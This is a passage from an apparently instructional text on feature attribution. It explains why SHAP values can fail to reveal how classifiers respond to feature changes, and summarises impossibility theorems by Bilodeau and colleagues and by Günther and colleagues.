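The averages also include the sign of each change, so a sentence that raises the rating can cancel one that lowers it. A language model that picked the best and worst examples of feedback could therefore appear to have chosen badly even if its sentences were very influential. Averaging the absolute changes would avoid this. SHAP has another advantage in the test because it chooses sentences by estimating the effect of removing them.

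The fine-tuned networks did no better than always predicting the same rating, which gives an average error of 0.96 points. Their errors were 0.96 to 1.00, and DeBERTa's predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.16. Even a faithful explanation of these models would reveal very little about what makes feedback good.

### An impossibility result

Kernel SHAP found the code words because the question was close to the one it answers, namely which words matter when others are present or missing. Analysts often want to know something else, such as whether slightly longer words would make a classifier rate a text as harder. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP values alone can be no better than guessing for questions of this second kind. The theorem has three assumptions:

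- The attribution method is complete, like Shapley values, and linear. Here linear means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.
- The feature can vary continuously around the example, and some of the background data lie outside the range of interest.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class, which includes functions that behave in a given way near the example and follow different straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

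Suppose an analyst uses SHAP values to decide whether a model's output is flat or rising near an example. Specificity is the probability of recognising a flat model, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based only on SHAP values can beat that trade-off.

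A feature's SHAP value does not reliably show how a classifier's output responds to small changes in that feature. Suppose a classifier's only feature is average word length, which is three letters in every background text and five in the text to explain. The SHAP value is the output at five minus the output at three. If both outputs are 0.6, the value is zero, whether the output is rising, falling or flat around five. If the output is 0.6 at five and 0.1 at three, the value is 0.5, even if the output is flat around five and a small change in word length would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a flexible class of models, any SHAP value can occur with any behaviour near the example.

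The theorem means that, without knowing more about the model, an analyst can't infer from a positive SHAP value that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a value of zero that changing it would have no effect. Both inferences failed in earlier examples. The theorem concerns the hardest models, so SHAP might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables of measurements and three sets of images, but no text, and SHAP was close to guessing in almost every case.

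SHAP reveals the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and it can support conclusions about other restricted classes, such as the models in Chen and Guo's proof, which never respond negatively to a cue. The theorem also doesn't cover a feature with only two values, such as whether a noun ends in *-a*, because no other values lie between them. SHAP values can still be read literally, as shares of one prediction.

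In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a related result that matters for the many studies that use decision trees. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it, and they prove that SHAP explanations are not informative when the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative.

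Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model on many altered inputs. They consider a model whose output can't change faster than its features do, and ask whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. For ten features at once, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect at least 90% of the time, without false alarms. By the same formula, one feature needs only five runs. Many linguistic cues have so few values that an analyst can try them all. For example, the analyst can replace the final *-a* of *la mirena* with every other letter in turn to see how a classifier for the invented language responds.
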